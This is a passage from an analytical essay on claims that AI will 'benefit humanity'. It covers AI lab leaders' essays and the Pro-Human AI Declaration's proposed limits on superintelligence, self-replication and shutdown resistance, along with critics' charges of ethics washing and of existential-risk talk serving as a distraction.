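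That is a sensible reason for building narrower systems, though "superintelligence" is an odd name for them. Suleyman's first example of what Microsoft wants to build also fits the idea of a narrow system badly, because a personal companion that helps everyone learn, get things done and feel supported would cover a large part of life. He also promises AI that will always serve our interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Microsoft could hope to keep that promise only while its systems stay limited enough not to need that research.

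Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". The launch also had a commercial side. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had until then barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as Microsoft trying to catch up in one. Suleyman may well believe what he writes about safety, but Microsoft would have had reason to start such a team anyway.

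Suleyman also admits to a "collective action problem" in which less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from indispensability. Care takes time and money, so a careful company may fall behind and lose the influence that was its reason for taking part. If it drops its precautions to keep up, it is no longer the careful company described in the fourth premise.

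That fourth premise is also empirical, and a company can't support it just by listing its own safety measures, because they have to be compared with those of the companies it would displace. The strongest evidence would come from cases where caution put a company at a commercial disadvantage. If a company repeatedly gave up its precautions when a rival released something better, people would have good reason to doubt the premise. They would have some reason to believe it if the company accepted a real loss of market share for the sake of safety.

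### Barkett's comparison of the two 2024 essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how the laboratories present their case by comparing Altman's essay, which is about a thousand words long, with Amodei's, which is at least ten times as long. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording assigns authority, responsibility and blame.

Barkett treats the essays as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future that technology is supposed to bring. Jasanoff and Kim mainly studied governments, and one of Barkett's examples is "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear power. Amodei compares his own coalition of democracies to the same programme. Once people take such a picture for granted, other futures stop occurring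 to them, and whoever is building the technology seems to be acting for everyone. Voters can remove a government that promotes such a picture, but Barkett worries that the public has no similar way to hold a company accountable.

He finds four moves that he says the essays share.

The first move is to disclaim prophecy while making prophecies. Amodei writes that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. As evidence that Altman does the same, Barkett cites his concession that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story". This admits a risk but does not disclaim prophecy, so the move is clear only in Amodei's essay.

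The second is to present AGI as inevitable. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path suggests the destination already exists, when particular companies and investors are choosing to build something. Amodei writes that AI will help people reach democracy and Enlightenment values sooner, since this is "where humanity was already headed". But Barkett makes Amodei sound more certain than he is. Amodei claims only a "statistical tendency", and earlier in the essay he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely".

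The third is to concede risks inside an optimistic frame. Altman expects AI to disrupt the labour market, but writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Barkett calls Altman's sentence about the story not being entirely positive his only concession to risk, but overlooks a passage that would have helped Barkett's own case. In it, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Altman warns that without enough infrastructure AI will be something "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people". His remedy is more chips and energy, which OpenAI also needs. The magazine thought AI was more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few people with the resources and skills to use it.

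The pattern fits Amodei less well. Barkett proposes telling serious concessions from rhetorical ones by checking whether they narrow what the author claims afterwards. By that test, some of Amodei's concessions are serious, since he predicts less about growth than about medicine, and still less about democracy. He later wrote a companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

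The last move is to imply that the company is indispensable without mentioning that it is a business. Barkett notes that "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm, and that neither author names any alternative to companies like his own. Amodei ends by writing that "we have the opportunity to play some small role" in making the future he describes real, where "we" could mean everybody or Anthropic. But Barkett is wrong that neither essay mentions commercial dynamics, since Amodei writes of market forces and warns that praising AI's benefits can amount to "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting one's own investments.

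Barkett infers from these similarities that the rhetoric comes at least partly from the two companies' position. The companies are competitors with different cultures and had reason to sound different, yet their leaders' essays are built in the same way. The evidence is thin, because there are only two essays, published within weeks of each other, and Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, so the two men shared many of their ideas before they were rivals. Barkett accepts that imitation may explain some of the likeness, and that he has no contrasting case, such as a company in a similar position whose leader writes differently. A better test would include essays by people who expect the same future but don't run an AI company. If those essays had the same four features, the features would come from the writers' beliefs and not from their jobs.

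Suleyman's post, a year later, partly fits this pattern. He rejects the race while taking part in it, and calls AI "the next phase" of a long human journey. But he makes Microsoft's interest fairly plain by naming the company throughout and advertising for staff at the end. He also suggests that people should consider paths away from superintelligence as well as towards it.

Barkett also says that his method can't establish how readers respond. He calls the essays attempts to project a future, which may or may not have taken hold. There is a small sign that Altman's has taken hold inside OpenAI, which started a blog called Intelligence Age in August 2026. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that the blog's team would ask how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency. The posts reflect only their authors' views, and the blog's title isn't evidence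 about the public.

### What companies write about safety

Chief executives' essays are a small part of what the laboratories publish. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, used the same general method on 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and collected the first 25 results for each company, leaving out duplicates, marketing and irrelevant pages. The collection, finished in July 2025, has 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 guidance or research documents. Two of the researchers independently coded small samples and compared the results to develop a list of themes, which one of them then applied to the full set.

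They found that the companies present themselves as indispensable stewards of AI safety. OpenAI does this by claiming in its Charter that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, and by naming the experts on its safety committee. Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation work best for the vast majority of problems, but conceded that leaving the most transformative uses to companies would be "undemocratic". Anthropic supported regulation but wanted it to be "as surgical as possible".

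De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, their users and governments, but rarely specify who would face consequences if something went wrong. This matters for the argument from indispensability because it makes a company's claim to be careful hard to check. Anthropic, for instance, compares the testing of AI to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights for new aircraft. In those industries, the operator or manufacturer also needs a licence or certificate from a public authority, which can refuse it.

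The study has considerable limits. The researchers read only public documents, so they can't tell how the companies behave internally. Their search terms select pages on which a company discusses its own responsibilities, so it is unsurprising that companies describe themselves there as responsible. The researchers also acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise, and that learning how audiences react would require surveys or experiments.

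### The companies' reply

The laboratories' best reply to both studies is that a sincere person would write the same sentences. Suppose someone believes that AGI is coming, that it could cure most diseases but might also kill everyone, and that her own company takes the danger more seriously than the others do. She will write that AI is on its way, describe the cures, admit the risks and explain why her company should be involved. Someone who believed none of it and wanted to raise money might write much the same essay, so a reader can't tell from the text which of them wrote it.

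Barkett could accept this. He writes that the gap between Amodei's modest opening and his grand predictions is "not evidence of bad faith". His concern is how much authority the essays claim for the companies, and it applies even if every word is sincere.

The companies can also point out that their leaders warned about AI before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His "lights-out" remark doesn't support this point, because he made it after ChatGPT's release. Suleyman signed the open letter of January 2015. In 2017, Amodei signed the Asilomar principles, one of which deals with catastrophic and existential risks. He worked at OpenAI then, and it had no commercial product.

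These dates are strong evidence against the charge that the leaders invented the danger to market their products, but weaker evidence about the companies' judgement today. Warnings can attract donors and researchers to a new laboratory as well as customers to a model, and people who began with honest fears may judge their own precautions more kindly once billions of dollars depend on them. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman now run competing efforts, and at most one of them can be right in thinking his is the most careful.

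## The pro-human case that some systems should not be built

Campaigners who call themselves pro-human think nobody should build certain systems, at least for now, because those systems couldn't serve humanity no matter who owned them. The heads of the laboratories disagree about which company is careful enough to build superintelligence, but these campaigners reject that choice.

Their argument depends on what it means to serve someone. Andreessen and Bostrom judge AI mostly by its results, such as lives saved or lengthened. The campaigners also care who is in control, and think AI serves people only while people can direct it, refuse it and switch it off. A superintelligence that cured every disease but that nobody controlled might still benefit people, as a good guardian benefits a child, but by this definition it wouldn't serve them. Someone who cares only about results would see no loss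 in that, but the campaigners think losing control of our own affairs would be a harm in itself, even if a machine managed them well.

People who make the pro-human case object to both replacement and loss of control, and one can happen without the other. A hospital might replace its nurses with software it fully controls, while a system that nobody can control might leave all the nurses in their jobs. Proof that a system is safe would reassure people who fear losing control of it, but not people who fear losing their work or their place in other people's lives.

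### What the declaration refuses and requires

The main text of this position is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 4 March 2026. Its preamble describes two paths. One is a "race to replace", in which AI replaces people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". On the other, companies build "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that add to what people can do.

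The final text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* then lists 33 principles under five themes, with seven each under the first, third and fifth and six each under the other two. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, also gives 33, but AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. A draft on the drafting workshop's website prints one clause twice, which makes 34 entries and probably explains AFP's figure.

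Some of the principles are hopes that nearly anyone could endorse, such as that AI developers should concentrate on real problems. The table lists the main clauses that call for refusing or requiring something specific.

| Theme | To refuse | To require |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | A race to superintelligence; systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | An off-switch; independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control; honest claims about capabilities |
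| Avoiding concentration of power | AI monopolies; bailouts and exemptions from oversight | Democratic support for major changes to work and society |
| Protecting the human experience | Exploiting children's emotional attachment; addictive design; AI that poses as a human or a professional | Tests of chatbots before release, for example for increased suicidal thoughts; labels on AI-generated content |
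| Human agency and liberty | Legal personhood for AI; exploiting data about users' mental states | Rights to see, correct and delete personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Using AI to escape legal liability; undue influence over regulation | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; a way to find out why a system caused harm |

The clause on superintelligence is the most far-reaching. It calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". This puts the burden of proof on the builders, whereas accelerationists put it on whoever wants to wait. Companies would also no longer decide whether superintelligence would benefit humanity. But the clause doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or whether "public" means Americans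 or everyone, and the declaration doesn't define superintelligence.

Scientists may find it hard to agree about a kind of machine nobody has built. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI to test. The clause prohibits only superintelligence, so it would let them build one. But an AGI that was good at AI research might soon improve beyond that level. The declaration covers that case by ruling out systems designed so they can improve themselves autonomously.

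That rule is hard to apply because a general-purpose model that writes good software can also write software for copying files or training another model, even if nobody designed it to. If the rule covers only systems designed for those tasks, it will miss most of the danger, but if it covers any system capable of them, it might rule out coding systems that companies already sell.

The off-switch requirement is easier to meet, perhaps too easy. Under it, "human operators" must be able to shut down a powerful system promptly. When a company lets anyone download a model, each person who runs a copy is an operator who can shut that copy down, but nobody can shut down all the copies.

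AFP described another demand as criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. But the clause covers only executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems or ones causing catastrophic harm". If a chatbot gave an adult dangerous medical advice, its developer might have to pay damages under a different clause, but no executive would go to prison under this one.

### How the institute built the coalition

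The institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. The workshop's website lists people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union. A draft of the text already existed. According to Hardin, the coalition wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

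The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that corporate interests had dominated other events because of their size and money. At Asilomar in 2017, by contrast, executives had helped to write the principles. The workshop's website does list the chief executive of Conjecture, an AI start-up, but no frontier laboratory had any input into the text.

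At least 94% of those present approved each position in the declaration, so every one would have passed the 90% threshold used at Asilomar. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the organisers chose whom to invite, and attendees were unlikely to object to making AI companies liable when no large AI company was there.

The signatories now include 313 organisations as well as individuals. Among them are Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the American Federation of Teachers; and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to a correction to Nguyen's article, the institute at first named the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, as a signatory, but the body that signed was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate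 entity.

In the PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The Future of Life Institute alone signs the preamble, which includes the sentence about AI serving humanity.

This may help explain how Suleyman could sign while running a team that builds what he calls humanist superintelligence. He could also argue that his systems will have limits on what they do by themselves, and so aren't the kind the campaigners want to prohibit. Since the declaration doesn't define superintelligence, nobody can check that argument against the text.

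### From "beneficial" to "pro-human"

For years the institute called good AI "beneficial". The declaration never uses that word, and "benefits" appears only in a clause about sharing them. "Beneficial" describes effects, so a company could always claim that its product's good effects outweighed the bad ones. "Pro-human" instead describes being on a side, which implies that someone is on the other side.

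The declaration gives duties to companies, legal liability to developers and a veto of sorts to the public. The 2015 letter had grouped all three together as "we". The declaration is clearer as a result, but a laboratory head would find it much harder to sign. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, told Nguyen that it was not an attempt to redo the Asilomar principles. He explained that former colleagues now ran major corporations and were trying to reach AGI before their rivals.

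The institute still uses some of its older language. Hardin's release describes its mission as steering technology "towards benefitting life", and Tegmark told AFP that AI has "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish".

The clause on superintelligence is older than the rest of the declaration, as the institute had already called for the same prohibition, with the same two conditions, in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The early signatories of that statement included Bengio, Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, as well as Bannon, Beck and Rice. The statement also contrasted useful AI tools with superintelligence, which it described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The declaration repeats the contrast without that description.

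The 2025 statement made one demand, so anyone who signed it supported that demand. In the declaration, the prohibition on superintelligence is one of 33 clauses. The longer list attracts people who care mainly about children or jobs, but their signatures are weaker evidence that they want the prohibition.

The public campaign run by Ekō, an activist group, dilutes the case further. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) tells readers that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out" and invites them to sign the declaration. On another campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, supporters pledge themselves to a future in which AI serves people and call on governments to hold AI companies accountable. The page also reproduces the clause that would prohibit superintelligence, but the pledge itself doesn't mention superintelligence, so lawmakers couldn't tell from the signatures how many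 supporters want the prohibition.

### The encyclical and human dignity

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a religious appeal of the same kind. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, and this one is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to industrial labour.

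The date suggests how Leo XIV sees AI. He had told the cardinals in May 2025 that he took his name partly because of Leo XIII's letter *Rerum Novarum*, since AI was bringing another industrial revolution. In that letter, Leo XIII defended private property, rejected socialism and didn't ask anyone to stop building factories, but he insisted that employers owed workers a living wage and must not treat them as things to make money from.

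"The human person" also means something different from "humanity". In Catholic teaching, each person has dignity because God created them, regardless of how useful they are to others. Someone who wants to safeguard each person can't easily accept harm to a few for the sake of the rest. Dignity is also a reason to object to machines replacing people, even when nobody loses money. A man who receives a generous income because machines have made his work pointless may still feel he has lost something. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute makes a secular version of this point in a statement published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, calling work "an essential element of human dignity".

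Judging a particular machine by its effect on dignity is harder. A robot that washes a disabled man might spare him embarrassment or deprive him of company, and two people who cared equally about his dignity could disagree about the robot.

The Vatican has also applied the idea to war. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that in July the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome, as an outgrowth of the encyclical. The assembly ended with the signing of a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

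### Tools and replacements

The campaigners want AI tools but not AI that replaces people. Critics can fairly object that most tools replace somebody, as electronic computers replaced the people, also called computers, who did calculations by hand.

Suppose a hospital employs ten radiologists and buys software that lets each of them read twice as many scans. If the number of scans stays the same, the hospital now needs only five radiologists. If scans become cheaper and doctors order twice as many, it still needs all ten. The software is the same in both cases, so one can't tell by inspecting it whether it is a tool or a replacement. The answer also depends on whom one asks, since software that replaces five radiologists is still a tool for the manager who dismisses them.

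One could instead call a system a tool if a person controls it, but control has to mean more than making the final decision. A radiologist who has to approve hundreds of scans a day without time to look at them has only formal control. The drafters anticipated this problem, since they want people to have the "capacity" to understand and override AI systems as well as the authority. That is a better test, though someone would have to measure the capacity, perhaps by planting errors among the scans and counting how many the radiologist catches.

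Campaigners can reply that many useful distinctions have unclear cases and that superintelligence is a clear one. Tegmark told AFP that it can "by definition" replace every human job. If he is right, people can disagree about radiology software and still recognise superintelligence as a replacement for human workers.

The campaigners also need the distinction less than their slogan suggests, because none of the 33 principles forbids employers from replacing workers with AI. The closest is the demand for democratic support when AI transforms work. Another principle protects family, friendship and faith communities from AI that would supplant them, but it doesn't protect jobs. Ekō's petition lists, as further reading, a news article about nurses in New York who lost their jobs to AI, but no clause in the declaration would clearly have saved those jobs. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's own statement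 goes further, calling for AI that doesn't displace workers and for more collective bargaining.

### What the limits would cost

The preamble promises "unprecedented health and prosperity" from controllable tools. Much of the disagreement with accelerationists is about whether such tools can deliver this. If specialised systems can find cures almost as fast as a superintelligence could, a prohibition would cause few deaths, and Andreessen's talk of murder would be much less persuasive. But many people would die waiting if ending ageing requires a machine with far better general abilities than ours.

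AlphaFold, a narrow Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is some evidence for the campaigners' case. It earned two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize. But predicting a protein's shape is only one step in making a medicine, and nobody knows how much a collection of such tools could achieve. Some supporters of an international ban on superintelligence concede that a ban would mean giving up useful abilities, but they think racing to build superintelligence would be worse.

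According to AFP, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work "doomerism" that will slow innovation and cede ground to China. A campaigner might answer that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. That is a good reason for an American company not to build it, but it also means that a Chinese superintelligence would endanger Americans. Since an American law couldn't prevent one, the campaigners' argument supports an international agreement, which the declaration doesn't propose.

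### Whether the coalition would survive a bill

People who agree that AI should serve humanity can still vote differently on a law. Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA* reports that Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme who attended the workshop, described the signatories to CNBC as ranging from reasonable techno-optimists to near-Luddites.

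The text leaves progressives and conservatives plenty to disagree about. Progressives might want to share AI's prosperity through taxes and public services, and conservatives through wages that can support a family. Many on the right would distrust a new independent regulator with real authority to prohibit AI systems. The two sides would also disagree about the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's wish for more collective bargaining.

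One agreement may have narrowed before publication. Allen told Nguyen that the people in New Orleans quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the published text rules out AI control only of weapons of mass destruction.

Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped with the drafting, sees the coalition as an alliance of political opponents that can put more pressure on lawmakers than her union could alone. Its members could back a bill on chatbots and children and still oppose each other over taxes. Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee opposition from the left or the right. He is probably too optimistic, because opposition usually appears once a bill specifies who will pay.

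The little that has happened since fits the idea of cooperation on narrow issues. Five days after the release, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI, neither of which restricts what a company may build. A harder test would be whether Bannon and Public Citizen, the progressive advocacy group that also signed, would both support a bill that defined superintelligence and created an agency to prohibit it.

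### Whose interests count

Some people reject the assumption that only human interests matter. The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dismisses an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and the PDF links to Altman's 2017 blog post "The Merge", apparently as an example. Altman argued that people would probably merge with machines, and that this might be the best outcome because the alternative was for machines to surpass us. He wanted to alter humanity so that machines would not replace it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes closer to wanting humanity replaced. He argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of fearing it.

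The campaigners can justify limits without refuting Sutton. Even if a world run by machines would be good, the people alive now would lose their place in it, and few have agreed to that.

A more moderate critic might want humanity to survive but think that animals, or AI systems that could suffer, also matter. The drafters partly accommodate this view. They oppose legal personhood for AI and add that nobody should design systems "such that they deserve personhood", which concedes that a machine could deserve it. Someone who worries about machine suffering can support that rule because not building such systems prevents their mistreatment.

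If a company built such a machine anyway, the machine would deserve personhood by the declaration's own standard, but the declaration would still deny it legal personhood. A campaigner could answer that the law could protect these machines from cruelty without treating them as persons, as it does with animals. That would prevent some suffering, but animal-welfare laws still let people own animals, and a being that deserved personhood would presumably have a claim not to be owned.

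## The critics' case that the phrase hides who gains and who decides

Critics of the appeal to benefit object that the word "humanity" lets a speaker avoid explaining who will gain, who will lose and who agreed to it. Nurses, hospital managers, software engineers and shareholders all belong to humanity, but one AI system can make some of them better off at the expense of the others. The critics include ethicists, civil-rights groups and AI researchers who used to work for large technology companies, and most of them don't oppose AI as such.

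### No named beneficiary

The best evidence for this charge comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review of 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Companies issued 19 of them and government agencies 18, and the collection includes OpenAI's Charter and the Asilomar principles. Transparency came up in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68 and avoiding harm in 60. Only 41, just under half, mentioned doing good, a category that covered words such as "benefits", "well-being" and "common good".

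Jobin and colleagues found that the documents often mention promoting good but rarely define it. The few definitions range from enhancing the human senses to peace, happiness and economic prosperity. The documents also differ on who should benefit. Several name "humanity" or "everyone", others "society" or "as many people as possible", and one names "all sentient creatures". Companies tended to write about benefits to their customers, and one document proposed customer demand as proof that AI does good. Any product that sells would pass that test, even one that its users regret or that helps them by harming someone else.

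These documents also came mostly from rich countries, so most of the people who were promised benefits had little part in writing them. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country issued any on its own.

The review covers only what organisations wrote, so it can't show whether a company with a vague text treats people badly. It also predates ChatGPT.

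Defenders of the phrase can reply that founding texts are usually vague. The American constitution includes "promote the general Welfare" among its purposes without listing who gets what, and hardly anyone considers that deceptive. But legislatures turn the constitution's words into laws, courts hear complaints, and voters can replace the legislators. Most of the AI guidelines had no comparable institutions to interpret and enforce them. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear who should enforce the guidelines, or what to do when two principles conflict. A vague promise does little harm if an institution will later make it precise, but otherwise the company that made the promise gets to interpret it.

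Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, extend the complaint to the technology. They call AGI a "vague signifier" for something that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. If neither the technology nor the benefit has a fixed meaning, nobody can show that a company broke its promise. But people can recognize progress in AI without agreeing on what AGI is, just as they can tell that someone is getting richer without agreeing on what counts as "rich." AI models have kept improving since Hanna and Bender wrote.

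### Ethics washing

Critics who speak of "ethics washing" suspect that companies make vague promises deliberately, to delay laws. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner thought that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. He describes a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company acted, but blamed the British government for a scandal in which the company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

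The best-known case came a year later. The European Commission had asked 52 experts, among them the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, to write ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of them worked for companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague were assigned to define "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI that conceals what it is. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and the final text mentions only "concerns" and "tensions" for developers to weigh.

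Metzinger calls this ethics washing, and thinks that the longer such a debate lasts, the longer companies can do business without new laws. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) complained that the guidelines' concrete recommendations had "no real normative substance". Häggström (2019), who had worked with him on passages that the group didn't adopt, shared his disappointment. Even so, Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

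The European Union eventually passed the AI Act in 2024. It bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public, so it partly covers two of the red lines. If companies hoped that talking about ethics would prevent a law, they failed, though they may have delayed it by several years.

It is hard to prove why anyone takes part in a debate. Wagner offers six criteria for serious commitments, and an outsider can check most of them without knowing anyone's motives:

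- The organisation involves the people affected early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees it.
- It explains how and why it made its decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It doesn't treat ethics as a substitute for human rights.
- It states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

The Asilomar principles do fairly well on the fourth, because the organisers described how they chose the principles and how much support each one needed. They fail the second, because no independent body checks whether the signatories follow them.

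### Authority over everyone's future

Someone who promises to benefit humanity also claims, in a way, to represent it. Barkett raised this worry about the essays by Altman and Amodei. More broadly, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in 2025, because a machine that is supposed to solve every problem takes priority over any particular solution.

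The institute cites as an example Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are bad at coordinating and that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute answers that solving climate change will also take political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes. It adds that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to explain how the fix would work, while promoters of AGI only have to predict that everything will change.

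The institute also thinks talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought against facial recognition in classrooms. If AGI is about to transform all work, their knowledge of wards and classrooms seems to matter less, and people who understand AI models become authorities on medicine and schooling.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and the United States. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours enhancing human bodies and minds, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread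 in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to work instead on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, it settles less than they suggest. Some founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and doctors still rely on their methods. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that AI ethicists and safety researchers make about each other, including two replies to Gebru and Torres. One is that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together distinct ideas, and the other is that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, likewise asks whether the label tells us anything. A person's beliefs matter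 if he wants to speak for everyone, since someone who thinks some people are worth less than others can hardly represent them all. But critics would have to show that particular people believe this, and membership of a movement isn't enough to show it.

The advice to work on defined tasks doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but they would struggle to test a structure meant for any purpose. Gebru and Torres reach a position close to that of the pro-human campaigners, though for different reasons.

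A laboratory could answer that its chips and money give it power over the future whatever words it uses. A company that promised only to enrich its shareholders would have the same power and would admit no duty to anyone else. This is a good reason for a laboratory to keep promising to benefit humanity, but it doesn't meet the nurses' demand for a say in decisions about their work.

The AI Now Institute also claims that people who warn loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because their warnings make AI look powerful. It gives examples but no measurements. The claim is also hard to reconcile with recent warnings that come with a demand to prohibit superintelligence.

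### Whether the distant future crowds out the present

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, investigates the effects of automated decisions. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously but object to reasoning in which the distant future nearly always takes priority.

Suppose, for example, that a research programme has one chance in a million of preventing extinction, and that extinction would prevent 82 billion future births. The programme is then worth 82,000 lives on average, more than a hospital that is certain to save 10,000. If the future population were larger, an even smaller chance would be enough to outweigh the hospital.

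Loi and colleagues reply that the one-in-a-million figure is somebody's opinion, unlike the odds of a coin toss. The calculation also leaves out rights, which they think can't simply be outweighed by benefits to other people. And they suspect that it favours dangers that are easy to model. For example, human rights violations might erode democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but longtermists give far less attention to such a chain of causes.

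They add that the emphasis on extinction suits companies. If a superintelligence stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. But a law against discrimination by algorithms could cost a company money next year.

These objections work well against arguments that depend on trillions of future people. But one can fear extinction while counting only people now alive, as the calculation of the harm from delay showed. Any estimate of the risk, including zero, is still a guess.

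Bristow and colleagues found that the underlying disagreement between the two groups is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Neither group has to be cynical to disagree about spending, since someone who thinks escape is practically impossible will see any money spent on the risk as wasted, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will find present spending far too small.

### The distraction argument step by step

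Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. Their version has two premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI.
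2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and some of the new money could go towards fixing present problems.

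Executives are prominent in policy debates too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside them. They also note that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries while playing down the risks. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they attribute that lobbying to ordinary commercial interest. This is plausible, although a list of signatories can't show whom ministers listen to.

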